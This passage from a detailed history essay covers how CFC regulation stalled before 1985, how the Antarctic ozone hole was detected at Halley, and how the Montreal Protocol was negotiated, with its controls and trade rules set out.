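Both sides also had good arguments. The Americans could argue that capping the capacity of half-used factories would not reduce emissions at all. The Europeans could reply that a spray ban would leave every other use of CFCs free to grow, and the industry's own figures support this. Sales for uses other than sprays grew by about 5.5 per cent a year from 1976 to 1981. If the whole world had given up CFC sprays in 1981, total sales would have fallen immediately by about a third, but growth at that rate would have brought them back to their old level in about eight years.

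The two measures would have worked well together, since a spray ban would have cut production immediately and a ceiling, if set low enough, would have kept it down. Neither side accepted the other's proposal.

### The work that continued

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer in 1977, which called for research and monitoring. In 1981 it decided to draft a framework convention, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. A framework convention sets out general duties and procedures and leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols.

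UNEP's ozone committee also collected the information governments would need to set any limits. The Chemical Manufacturers Association gave it the production figures quoted above. Accountants had compiled these from questionnaires to manufacturers, though nobody independently checked them. Without such figures, governments could hardly have agreed on a baseline for measuring cuts.

In the United States, the Clean Air Act still required the EPA to report to Congress on the ozone layer every two years. The agency therefore commissioned the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), the Academy report that cut the estimate of ozone loss to between 5 and 9 per cent. The act also required the EPA to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger public health. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council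 sued the agency, arguing that the notice of its abandoned October 1980 proposal had amounted to a finding that CFCs posed such a danger. The EPA eventually settled by agreeing to a timetable for deciding whether to regulate.

On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Andersen and colleagues count 34 countries that agreed to it, and more than 20 signed. The parties promised to cooperate on research and observation, exchange information, and adopt policies against activities that might harm the ozone layer. The convention mentioned CFCs only in an annex, as part of a long list of substances that might affect the layer. It contained no limits, which disappointed many supporters.

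The negotiators still asked UNEP to continue work on a CFC protocol, aiming to adopt one in 1987 if possible. In November 1985 the European Commission said the next steps would be a workshop on ways to control CFCs, with sessions in May and September 1986, and then the drafting of the protocol. It planned to review its own policy in time for the final negotiations.

The governments that met in Vienna had not yet heard of the ozone hole, which Joseph Farman and two colleagues did not report until May. More than 20 countries were therefore willing to commit themselves to a common process based on a theory, which is good evidence for the success reading. It is weaker evidence that they would have accepted binding limits on the same basis, since they had just failed to agree on any.

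### What the delay cost

From 1979 to 1985 the reporting companies made about 4.6 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, roughly 31 per cent of all they had ever made. The proposals under discussion would not have prevented most of this. If every country had accepted the American idea of 1980 and held CFC-11 and CFC-12 at their 1979 level and CFC-113 at its 1980 level, the companies would have made about 300,000 tonnes less of the three gases by the end of 1985, a reduction of only 6 per cent.

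A worldwide ban on CFC sprays would have done considerably more. Assuming spray use would otherwise have stayed at its 1981 level, a ban from 1982 to 1985 would have avoided up to 900,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, about a third of the total produced in those years. Because sprays had cheap substitutes, this was the clearest missed opportunity of the period, and European governments bear much of the responsibility for it.

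The period did produce a convention, a date for further talks, production figures and a practice of joint scientific assessment. For the 1985 assessment, six modelling groups calculated the same scenarios with the same reaction rates, which made it possible to distinguish disagreement about chemistry from disagreement about methods. Negotiators used all of this two years later. But the delay in regulation did not create any of it. UNEP's plan dates from 1977, before the American spray ban took effect, and diplomats could have drafted a convention while the EPA was limiting refrigerants.

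The more serious loss was probably the delay in developing substitutes. Even under a loose cap, companies would have known that the supply of CFCs would not grow, and would have had a reason to pay for testing and new factories. If DuPont was right that substitutes needed about five years, a firm American commitment in 1980 could have brought them to market around 1985, when governments were still arguing about CFCs in aerosol sprays.

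## 1957 to 1985: How ozone was monitored and why the hole was found late

The measurements that revealed the ozone hole began 17 years before anyone suspected CFCs. In 1957 and 1958, scientists from many countries studied the Earth and its atmosphere together in the International Geophysical Year. Gordon Dobson had organised a network of ozone stations in the 1930s, and according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*, the Geophysical Year greatly enlarged it. Britain measured ozone at Halley Bay, on the Atlantic side of Antarctica, and at a station later called Faraday, on the Antarctic Peninsula. The United States had an instrument at the South Pole from 1961, and Japan's Syowa station began measuring a few years later.

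Meteorologists wanted ozone readings from this network to improve weather forecasts and to test theories of how air circulates. Ozone in the lower stratosphere moves with the air, so it can be used to trace that circulation. The network was not designed to detect pollution, and meteorologists, who were interested in day-to-day changes, had little reason to compare one decade with another.

### How a Dobson spectrophotometer works

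The instrument compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The more ozone there is overhead, the fainter the first becomes relative to the second. An observer points the instrument at the Sun and turns a dial until the two signals match, and the dial reading gives their ratio. Leaving aside scattering by air and haze,

log(I1/I2) = K − (a1 − a2) × m × X

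I1 and I2 are the intensities of the two wavelengths at the ground, and a1 and a2 measure how strongly ozone absorbs each. X is the amount of ozone in a vertical column, and m is the length of the light's slanting path through the ozone layer divided by the length of a vertical path. K is the value the logarithm would have above the atmosphere.

Observers can work out K from the ground. As the Sun climbs, m falls while the amount of ozone usually hardly changes, so a day's readings plotted against m form a straight line. Extending that line to m = 0 gives K. Observers can also check the calibration, because a well-calibrated instrument should show a constant amount of ozone through an average day, according to the National Library of Scotland's *Back to the future*. Observers normally measure two pairs of wavelengths and subtract one result from the other, which cancels most of the effect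 of haze and of many faults in the instrument.

The method relies on sunlight, because measurements made by moonlight in winter are poor. At the South Pole, the Sun rises too late in the year to measure the early part of the spring loss, whereas Halley, further from the pole, gets usable light weeks earlier. The centre of the hole also tends to lie towards the Atlantic, on Halley's side. Halley was therefore a very good place to detect the hole, although Britain did not know about it when choosing the site.

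### Why nobody expected the loss in Antarctica

Models in the early 1980s predicted that chlorine would do most of its damage at altitudes between about 25 and 50 km. *The Ozone Hole* (Crutzen, 2004) explains that lower down, most of the chlorine ends up in the reservoir compounds chlorine nitrate and hydrochloric acid, which do not react with each other as gases. Scientists therefore thought that ozone in the lower stratosphere near the poles was largely inert.

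Scientists expected to see the first loss near 40 km, where ozone naturally varies little, and only a slight fall in the total amount of ozone overhead. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on NASA's ozone satellites, put the expected fall in the global total at about 1 per cent a decade. They note that natural variation and instrument drift would have hidden such a small change for ten years or longer.

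Many of the models were also one-dimensional, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air with average vertical mixing. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) criticised the habit of taking results for 30° north as global estimates by default. Antarctica has months of darkness and a ring of winds that isolates very cold air, both of which are absent at that latitude. Over Antarctica, reactions on cloud particles released chlorine from its reservoir gases, and the chlorine destroyed ozone between 14 and 22 km, where ozone is normally thickest. Crutzen lists five conditions that must all be present for the hole to form, and is not surprised that nobody predicted it.

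The models thus gave scientists no reason to examine Antarctica in spring. Joseph Farman, who ran the British ozone programme there, said in an oral history interview that the theory of the 1970s made high latitudes the last place to look for ozone loss (Steve Norton, *Joseph Farman*, 1999).

### Low Octobers at Halley

Farman had looked for trends before. In 1977 he and a colleague, Richard Hamilton, published a reworked version of the British record. They checked the data for January to March, when Antarctic ozone is steadiest. They found slight declines, but the records from Halley and Faraday did not match, and Farman put the declines down to noise.

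He had good reason for distrusting October averages. The winds that circle Antarctica in winter break up in spring, and ozone-rich air then floods in. In those years this could happen as early as mid-October or much later, so the date of the break-up alone could make an October average high or low.

Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 with a physics degree and no training in meteorology. One of his tasks was to clear a backlog of about ten years of handwritten ozone readings, which covered the period when the loss began. Typists entered the numbers, and Shanklin wrote programs to convert them into ozone amounts and catch mistakes. He told Norton (1999), in *Jon Shanklin*, that observers sometimes wrote down the time on the station's kitchen clock instead of universal time, or read a dial in the wrong direction and recorded 980 as 1020. The full records travelled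 by ship and usually took more than a year to reach Cambridge.

Accounts differ slightly on when the decline began. The Australian Antarctic Division's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole* dates it to the mid-1970s, while *Meet the scientist who discovered the hole in the ozone layer*, from Britain's research funding agency UKRI, dates it to the late 1970s. Shanklin thought he had noticed low October values by the end of that decade, but warned Norton that later events might have affected his memory.

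An open day in Cambridge in 1983 prompted Shanklin to look harder at the ozone readings. Newspapers were reporting that spray cans and Concorde might damage the ozone layer, which he thought unlikely, so he set out to reassure visitors by showing that the latest readings matched those of earlier decades. For the year as a whole they did, and the display showed no significant change, but the spring values looked low.

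In October 1983, after seeing readings of around 200 Dobson units at Halley, Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre to ask whether satellites confirmed them. He wondered if the 1982 eruption of El Chichón, a volcano in Mexico, had caused the low readings. Wallops handled balloons and rockets, not the ozone satellites, and he got no useful answer. A separate query to a satellite analysis centre in California got no reply.

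Shanklin kept processing data, and on 2 November 1984 he gave his colleagues a three-page draft showing that October ozone was falling. Farman was not fully persuaded, because the trend in October averages could not rule out his objection about the date of the spring break-up of the winds. So he compared ozone just before the polar night with ozone just after it. For about twenty years the two had been much the same, but now ozone was far lower when the Sun returned. The break-up could not explain this because it had not yet happened.

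### Ruling out the instrument

Farman also worried that the instrument had drifted. It had been at Halley for about 15 years, and the Survey did not ship its instruments abroad for comparison with the world standard. Farman thought the journey might do more harm than good, and it would interrupt the record.

Shanklin took a new instrument, number 123, to Halley in the southern summer of 1981–82 and ran it alongside the old one, number 31, for two weeks. The hut had room for only one, so the new instrument stood outside on the snow at about −12 °C. This was far outside the temperature range for which it had been calibrated, and the maker's temperature correction was wrong. After Shanklin worked out a better correction, the two instruments agreed.

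On Sunday 11 November 1984, Farman went into the office and called in the third member of the team, Brian Gardiner. They reworked the readings taken directly from the Sun, which are the most reliable, and went through the routine tests with standard lamps. They found some small jumps, but none close to the size of the fall in ozone.

The season of the loss was also strong evidence against an instrument fault. In the formula above, an error in K changes the calculated ozone by an amount proportional to 1/m, so the effect is larger when the Sun is high. At Halley's latitude, a drift large enough to take 100 units off a noon reading in mid-October would take about 70 off in mid-March and nearly 160 off at midsummer. Shanklin saw no change in March. A fault that depended on temperature was harder to exclude this way, but the instrument stood in a heated hut and the lamp tests showed no seasonal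 pattern.

Farman told an advisory committee that week that the change was real and that CFCs were probably the cause. By his account the announcement made little impression, though the committee told him to publish. The team submitted its paper to *Nature* on Christmas Eve. As Farman remembered it, one reviewer called the result impossible but thought it interesting enough to print if true.

The British chemical company ICI saw the paper before publication and objected that the part about CFCs was poor science. Farman more or less conceded the point but kept the passage because winds and temperatures over Halley had not changed and he could find no other explanation. Crutzen later judged that the three were right to blame CFCs, although their chemistry was wrong.

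*Nature* published the paper on 16 May 1985. October ozone over Halley had fallen by about a third, from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. The main graph plotted this fall alongside the rise in CFCs, with the CFC axis upside down and scaled so that the two matched. Shanklin admitted to Norton that they probably should not have adjusted the graph this way. The match was suggestive, but it did not prove that CFCs were the cause, because the team had chosen the scale to produce it.

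### Chubachi's report from Syowa

The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had reported low spring ozone first. He made special observations at Syowa from February 1982 to January 1983 and presented them on a poster at a conference in Greece in 1984. People at the conference told him to check his calibration, according to a reader comment by Martin Heimann on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). Chubachi's results appeared in a Japanese journal that December and in the conference proceedings, where few people noticed them.

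Chubachi deserves more credit than he usually gets, but his evidence from Syowa was weaker than the evidence from Halley. Farman and Shanklin both pointed out that Syowa lacked a long continuous record, so Chubachi could show that one spring had been unusual but not that ozone was declining. Syowa was also less well placed than Halley. Shanklin looked through published readings from other Antarctic stations and found a plausible fall at most of them, but none as clear as Halley's.

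### Did NASA's software throw the data away?

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since late 1978. In the popular story, its software deleted the low readings as errors, and NASA's scientists found the hole only after the British paper led them to recheck the data. Schmidt, a climate scientist, often told the story this way before he checked it.

The software kept all the readings and flagged those below 180 units as possible errors. Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team, explained this in a letter that the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The satellite made about 50 million ozone measurements a year, some of them inevitably faulty, and no reliable instrument had recorded a value that low before 1983.

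The limit also reflected how the satellite worked. It measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and software estimated total ozone by comparing these measurements with 21 standard profiles of how ozone might be distributed by height. The profiles' totals ranged from 200 to 650 units, and estimates far outside that range were unreliable.

Processing ran about nine months late, so the team did not work through the October 1983 readings until June 1984, according to Bhartia and McPeters. (Schmidt gives August, but according to McPeters's letter, the team was already studying the low values in July.) The number of flags had jumped. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours. The team first suspected a fault, because the satellite was years past its one-year design life, but soon ruled it out.

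NASA's scientists then needed a ground station to check the satellite readings against. The only suitable Antarctic data they had came from the South Pole, where the Dobson instrument had apparently recorded a normal 300 units when the satellite showed less than 180. The South Pole figures were wrong because the operator had used the wrong wavelengths, but nobody at NASA knew that yet.

Halley's readings would have settled the question, but Britain had not sent them to the world ozone archive in Canada. Farman saw little point in submitting raw figures that his team would later revise, and he admitted to Norton that the team had perhaps been a bit lazy. Shanklin's letter of the previous October had never reached the right people.

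New readings from the South Pole arrived in October 1984 and agreed with the satellite data. In December, the NASA team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, and Farman's British team sent its paper to *Nature*. The British paper came out first. In Prague, NASA showed a map of the low ozone extending across Antarctica.

McPeters traced the myth to a colleague who was asked on the American television programme *NOVA* why NASA had not been first, and who gave a wrong answer about work he was not directly involved in. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Farman gave a less flattering account. In a British Library interview that a reader quoted under Schmidt's article, he said that NASA had flagged about 70 per cent of that October's data and that nobody was looking. But the Prague summary, submitted five months before the British paper appeared,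 is strong evidence that the team had noticed.

By this account, the software did not delete the data, but that does not fully explain NASA's delay. McPeters wrote that ozone first fell below the threshold in 1983, so the flags cannot explain why nobody at NASA had reported the decline in earlier years. NASA's reworked series, published in 1986, showed that the lowest October averages had fallen by 40 per cent since 1979.

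Part of the explanation is that the satellite's ultraviolet instruments had deteriorated within a year of launch. An expert panel had judged them unfit to detect the small changes that models predicted, and NASA had no correction for total ozone until about 1983. The team was prepared for a tiny global trend and had little reason to expect a large one in a single region and season. Schmidt blames poor communication between isolated groups, which fits the evidence better than the story that a computer discarded the low readings.

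### How long was the delay?

A rough calculation suggests that the loss at Halley could have been detected between 1979 and 1981. If October ozone fell steadily from 300 units in 1976 to 200 in 1984, it dropped by about 12 units a year. Shanklin considered his first rough calibration accurate to about 10 per cent, or 30 units. On those assumptions, October 1979 would have been the first to fall outside the margin of error, and by the end of 1981 there would have been three such Octobers in a row.

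The comparison of the two instruments in early 1982 then removed the most obvious objection. A team that had processed each year's readings promptly and plotted the October values could probably have made a convincing case that year. The 1985 paper was therefore about three years late, give or take a year or two because real ozone values do not fall in a straight line.

Farman would have said this relied too much on hindsight. He told Norton that a year or two earlier the effect would have been smaller and the arguments much more confused, but by 1984 nobody needed a statistical test to see it. Shanklin thought the backlog might even have helped. Someone who processes each year's data as it arrives compares it with the previous year's, but he was comparing new readings with those from a decade earlier, so the difference stood out.

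Three years is short compared with the lifetimes of CFCs, but from 1982 to 1984 the main manufacturers produced about 1.9 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, roughly 13 per cent of all they had made by the end of 1985. An earlier discovery could have prevented only part of this production, because no government was going to stop it immediately.

The delay may have done more harm politically. If Halley had published a paper in 1982, the year the National Academy of Sciences sharply cut its forecast of ozone loss, supporters of regulation could have cited a measured loss against the falling estimates.

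Better monitoring could not have detected the ozone loss much before the late 1970s, because until then it was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. To prevent the damage altogether, governments would have had to act more firmly on the theory.

### If Halley had stopped measuring

In the early 1980s the British Antarctic Survey was looking for savings and considered cutting the ozone programme at Halley. Ozone levels did not seem to be changing, so there seemed little reason to keep measuring them. The Survey kept the programme, and it is unclear how seriously managers considered ending it.

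Crutzen wrote in his autobiographical chapter *The Background of an Ozone Researcher* that "it was a close call". He thought that without the persistence of Farman's team, the hole might have been discovered much later and governments would have felt far less urgency about CFCs. He saw a substantial risk that a second ozone hole would then have developed at high northern latitudes.

Schmidt disagrees, and thinks NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would have found the loss soon enough, with a similar effect on the treaty negotiations. His case is stronger on timing, because NASA had already arranged to present its results in August 1985, only three months after the British paper, and did not depend on Halley to confirm them.

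But NASA could not have replaced Halley's long record. Some scientists blamed the falling ozone on the Sun, whose activity rises and falls over about 11 years, and the Nimbus-7 data covered little more than half of one cycle, while Halley's record covered more than two. The South Pole record also went back to the early 1960s, but it missed the early spring and included the botched readings of 1983. Without Halley, the world would probably have known about the hole by the end of 1985 but might have argued longer about whether it was new and what had caused it.

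Luck played a smaller part in the discovery than Crutzen suggests, because three independent groups had recorded the loss by 1984 and two of them were about to announce it. It was luckier that Antarctica had any long ozone record, since the people who began it in the 1950s did not know it would be needed.

### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Scientists today would notice a similar loss much faster. Satellite ozone readings now become public almost immediately, and Schmidt expects that many people would quickly notice a sudden rise in bad data. Ground stations are still necessary because each new satellite differs slightly from the last. Bhartia and McPeters draw the same lesson from 1984, when their team had the right answer but could not trust it without a reliable ground measurement.

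Halley's ozone record now has gaps. By the winter of 2018 the Survey was again planning to leave the station empty during the dark months, and Shanklin was back at Halley testing an automatic instrument. The publication list *Meteorology and Ozone Monitoring* includes a 2021 paper by Lily Zhang, Susan Solomon and colleagues on using satellites to fill the gaps.

Some of the satellites are old too. NASA's Aura, launched in 2004, carries an instrument that measures ozone and chlorine monoxide at different heights, even during the polar night. NASA expected the satellite to run short of power in about 2026. Other satellites map total ozone, so scientists could still see the hole without Aura, but they would know less about the chemistry inside it.

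Budget cuts are a further threat to ozone monitoring. In May 2025 the White House proposed a 2026 budget that would have cut NASA's Earth science funding by about half and closed the research office of NOAA, which measures ozone at the South Pole. NOAA was still taking those measurements in October 2026.

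## 1985 to 1987: Whether the ozone hole produced the treaty

When the British paper on the ozone hole appeared in May 1985, governments already planned to adopt a protocol on CFCs in 1987. They adopted it on 16 September 1987, and many accounts treat the hole as the reason. IISD writes that the discovery "spurred on" the move to binding controls. Florian Jehn, in a 2026 essay comparing the treaty with climate agreements, writes that real progress started only after the discovery. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, treats the hole as a warning shot, though one that worked because institutions and solutions were ready.

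Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagreed. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), his testimony to the US Senate, he called the treaty "not a response to harmful developments or events, but rather preventive action". He said that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause.

If Benedick is right, governments restricted a profitable product because of a forecast; otherwise, they needed to see damage first.

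### What the delegates knew

The evidence for global ozone loss was still mostly theoretical. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level even showed a decrease.

But scientists now presented a common position. Around 1980, governments and agencies had produced six or seven separate assessments in about two years, and industry could point to the differences between them. Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA, worked to replace them with a single international assessment. About 150 scientists contributed to the version published in 1986. Watson did not let the sponsoring agencies review or censor it, as he told the sociologist Reiner Grundmann in 1995 (*Interview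 with Robert Watson*, 2015).

That assessment was cautious about Antarctica. Its text used the term "ozone hole" only when discussing the El Chichón eruption and unusual air circulation, but the assessment included NASA's colour maps of the loss (Grevsmühl and Briday 2023, *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*). In July 1987 a team from the State University of New York wrote in *Nature* that its Antarctic measurements left "little doubt" that chlorine was directly involved. The delegates in Montreal therefore had good reason to suspect CFCs, but they did not have proof. A second expedition collected stronger evidence, but its leaders did not announce their results until 30 September, two weeks after the signing.

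### On and off the record

The environmental policy scholar Edward Parson concluded that all the records of the negotiations fit the claim that delegates did not consider the ozone hole. Grevsmühl and Briday, who quote him, add that US government papers and many interviews confirm that not considering the hole was the official American strategy.

The hole is missing from the records partly by design. Watson told Grundmann that he wanted the United States to argue as if there were no hole. If governments used the hole to justify the treaty and it then turned out to be natural, the argument would "backfire completely". He thought the global threat was reason enough for a treaty. The records therefore show which arguments delegates used but are weak evidence of what persuaded them.

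One delegate recalled that Watson also presented pictures of the hole at the start of the Montreal negotiations. The delegate compared the negotiators to a jury told to disregard something: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain." Watson said the hole was irrelevant "on paper" to the American government, which had already decided what to push for. He believed it was very important to the Europeans, but called this a personal deduction. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official, negotiated the article on controls. In an oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, he described the discovery as one of the big events affecting the talks.

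All three men were speaking years later, and each got some details wrong. Watson dated the treaty's freeze to 1995 and Reinstein dated its 50 per cent cut to 1992. Benedick repeated the story that satellite computers had automatically rejected the low readings. By then they knew that CFCs had caused the hole, which made it easy to remember the hole as decisive. Benedick, however, had a reason to stress how much his delegation achieved without proof.

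Grevsmühl and Briday argue that the pictures also influenced the talks through the public. The *New York Times* printed a NASA map in November 1985, and American, French and Swiss television showed animations of the hole. A documentary about it aired in Britain on 3 September 1987, shortly before the last round of talks. The political scientist Karen Litfin wrote that the hole created "a sense of crisis". But Grevsmühl and Briday accept that nobody can measure the effect, that only a handful of images circulated, and that the press paid more attention to subjects such as Chernobyl.

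Grundmann's count of newspaper articles complicates this argument. He found far more coverage of CFCs and ozone in the United States than in Germany, although the European Community was the side that had to be persuaded. If the hole changed European policy, it probably did so mainly through officials who had seen Watson's maps.

Another political scientist, Peter Haas, emphasised people over events. He described a network of scientists, officials and diplomats, including Watson, Benedick and several EPA staff, who trusted the ozone science and favoured acting before there was proof. The network helps explain why pressure for a treaty never stopped, but it cannot by itself explain why governments that had failed to agree on any limits in March 1985 agreed on large ones in 1987.

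### Why DuPont accepted limits

Industry changed its position between those two dates. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, by then a coalition of about 500 producers and users, announced that it would accept international controls. DuPont told its customers much the same in a letter that month. Formal negotiations did not begin until December.

Benedick attributes the change to the growing scientific consensus. This can be only part of the explanation, because DuPont was still arguing that month that delay would do no harm. Sales were also rising again, so a company could see that unlimited growth was hard to defend even if it doubted that the danger was urgent.

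Companies also had reason to fear American rules that did not apply to their competitors. The settlement of the 1984 lawsuit had committed the EPA to decide whether to regulate CFCs, and American producers had already lost sales to Europe after the spray-can ban. That November, Richard Barnett of the Alliance published an article in the *New York Times* titled "The U.S. Can't Do the Job All Alone" (listed among the sources in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*). This reason best explains why the industry insisted that any limits be international.

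A third group of writers emphasises profit. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science foundation GESDA, the international relations scholar Adil Najam says the leading producers faced growing competition from countries such as Mexico, India and China. Limits on CFCs would move the market to substitutes, which the established companies could develop faster. Jehn likewise writes that industry changed its mind only after it had found substitutes.

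The timing does not fit this explanation very well. Grevsmühl and Briday object that in the mid-1980s the large companies still had no exact replacements for many uses. Watson told Grundmann that the companies had not done the toxicity tests, which take years. DuPont did have promising compounds and a lead over its British rival ICI, so it could hope to profit from limits, but it had little to sell yet.

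Fear of American law probably mattered most in 1986, and the prospect of selling substitutes made limits easier to accept. Neither depended on the hole, though it may have made companies think regulation more likely. Accepting controls was also very different from accepting deep cuts. That may be why Grevsmühl and Briday write that even the biggest American companies opposed a binding treaty until the last few months, while Benedick describes industry as supportive by September 1986.

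### The fight in Washington

In the spring of 1987 some officials in the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position and have Benedick dismissed. Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. After the idea leaked, newspapers mocked it as the "Ray-Ban plan". By Benedick's account, the ridicule and the reaction in Congress led Ronald Reagan himself to decide in favour of strong controls. American industry did not join the officials' campaign.

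Economic analysis helped the treaty's supporters. The President's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that, despite the uncertainties, the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the costs of limiting CFCs. The EPA published fuller estimates after the signing. They put the treaty's benefits to the United States at more than a hundred times the costs, and showed a large net gain even if the country acted alone.

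That ratio depends heavily on how one values lives saved far in the future, but the conclusion would have reversed only if costs had been vastly higher or the ozone loss vastly smaller. The analysis relied on the global models, which did not predict an ozone hole, so officials could justify strong limits on economic grounds without mentioning Antarctica.

### Tolba's numbers and the transatlantic compromise

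The European Community was the main opponent of deep cuts. Company executives often served on its member states' official delegations, and Benedick says the Americans once found a Community negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian microbiologist who headed UNEP, worked to bring the two sides together. He announced that governments would sign a protocol in the autumn of 1987, then met the most reluctant delegates in private and based his own proposals on what they told him, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Delegates could accept a number from Tolba more easily than the same number from an opponent. A footnote in UNEP's seventh draft of the treaty states that he inserted all the figures in the article on controls after informal talks in Brussels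 on 29 and 30 June. A freeze on two halons was still in square brackets, which usually mark text that governments have not agreed on.

The two sides also disagreed about what to limit. The Europeans wanted to limit production, while the Americans and most others wanted to limit consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports. Reinstein recalled that Europe exported about 40 per cent of what it made. It could therefore meet a 40 per cent cut in production by ending exports, which would leave supply to European users unchanged and make importing countries bear the whole loss.

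Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission decided over dinner and beer that the treaty should limit both. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate, Ingrid Kokeras, to do it. The EPA objected, and Reinstein had to overcome its resistance in Washington during the final session in Montreal.

### Would there have been a treaty without the hole?

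Governments would probably have agreed on some kind of treaty without the ozone hole, in 1987 or soon after. They had set the date before they heard of the hole. American industry had its own reasons to accept international limits, and American economists had found that the benefits of these limits would be many times their costs.

The hole may have mattered more for the treaty's strength than for its existence. In Vienna the two sides could not even agree on spray cans, yet thirty months later they agreed to halve their overall use of CFCs. At some point after the Vienna meeting, a senator asked Watson what he favoured, and he answered at least a freeze and a cut of about 20 per cent. His answer shows roughly what a cautious scientist thought the global evidence justified. The hole may well have helped persuade the Europeans to go from 20 per cent to 50, but the evidence for this is mostly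 recollection. It is reasonable to credit the forecast with the existence of a treaty, but much less certain that the forecast alone would have produced cuts this deep.

### What the governments agreed

The treaty covered eight substances in two groups. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British edition of the text, gives each one an ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much ozone a tonne would destroy compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The value was 1.0 for CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.6 for CFC-115. The halons had much higher values: 3.0 for halon-1211, 10.0 for halon-1301 and 6.0 for halon-2402. Governments had not yet settled the value for halon-2402 when they adopted the treaty.

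To check its compliance, a country multiplied the tonnage of each substance by that substance's ozone-depletion potential and added up the results within each group. It could choose which CFCs to cut, but it could not offset halons against CFCs because they were in separate groups. For instance, it could give up CFC-12 in spray cans while its electronics factories went on using CFC-113.

The limits below are percentages of each country's 1986 level. The freeze dates follow from the treaty's entry into force on 1 January 1989.

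| From | Substances | Consumption | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | CFCs | 100% | 100%, or up to 110% |
| 1 January 1992 | Halons | 100% | 100%, or up to 110% |
| 1 July 1993 | CFCs | 80% | 80%, or up to 90% |
| 1 July 1998 | CFCs | 50% | 50%, or up to 65% |

Countries could use the higher production limits only to supply developing countries that had joined, or to take over production from another party, for instance when it closed a plant. Governments could cancel the final cut only by a two-thirds majority of parties that together accounted for two thirds of consumption.

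The treaty required a freeze on halons but no cuts, even though they destroyed far more ozone per tonne than CFCs. Reinstein explained that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep halons for putting out fires in military aircraft, and that nobody yet knew when alternatives would be available.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled substances per person each year could delay every step by ten years, provided they stayed below that level during the delay. Their later cuts would start from their average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. The allowance reflected the view of an Indian diplomat who had told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem", to be solved by rich men. China and India had about 1.9 billion people, so if they joined they could together use about 570,000 tonnes a year.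 That is nearly two thirds of what the main manufacturers had reported making of the three leading CFCs in 1985.

Governments could also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. The parties would reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using expert panels' reviews of the science, technology and economics. They would then try to agree on changes by consensus. If they failed, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could change the cuts or the ozone-depleting potentials. The decision would bind every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after official notice. Adding a new substance required a formal amendment, which was slower.

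The treaty would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven countries had ratified it, together accounting for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The Vienna Convention also had to be in force by then. If governments met these conditions later, the treaty would enter into force 90 days afterward.

### Why joining pays once enough others have joined

Each party had to stop importing the eight substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's start. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export them to non-parties, and other parties had to count such exports as their own consumption. The parties would list products containing the substances, such as refrigerators, and ban their import from non-parties. Within five years they would decide whether to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, mainly electronics.

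To see how such rules change the decision to join, suppose there are ten identical countries. Joining the treaty costs a country 5 units, because it has to pay for substitutes. Each country that joins protects the ozone layer a little, which is worth 1 unit to every country, whether or not it has joined.

Without trade limits, a country that joins gives up 5 units and gains only 1 from its own contribution, so it is 4 units worse off whatever the others do. No country therefore joins, and each gets 0. If all ten joined, each would get 10 − 5 = 5.

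Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading, and that each loses 2 units for every country it can no longer trade with. If k of the other nine countries have joined, the tenth country gets

joining: (k + 1) − 5 − 2 × (9 − k)

staying out: k − 2 × k

| Other countries in the treaty | Joining | Staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −22 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | −13 | −3 | Stay out |
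| 5 | −7 | −5 | Stay out |
| 6 | −4 | −6 | Join |
| 9 | 5 | −9 | Join |

Once six other countries have joined, joining is the better choice, and its advantage grows with each new member. The example has two stable outcomes, in which either nobody joins or everyone does. The trade limits do not help a country that joins first, because it would cut off its trade with all the others.

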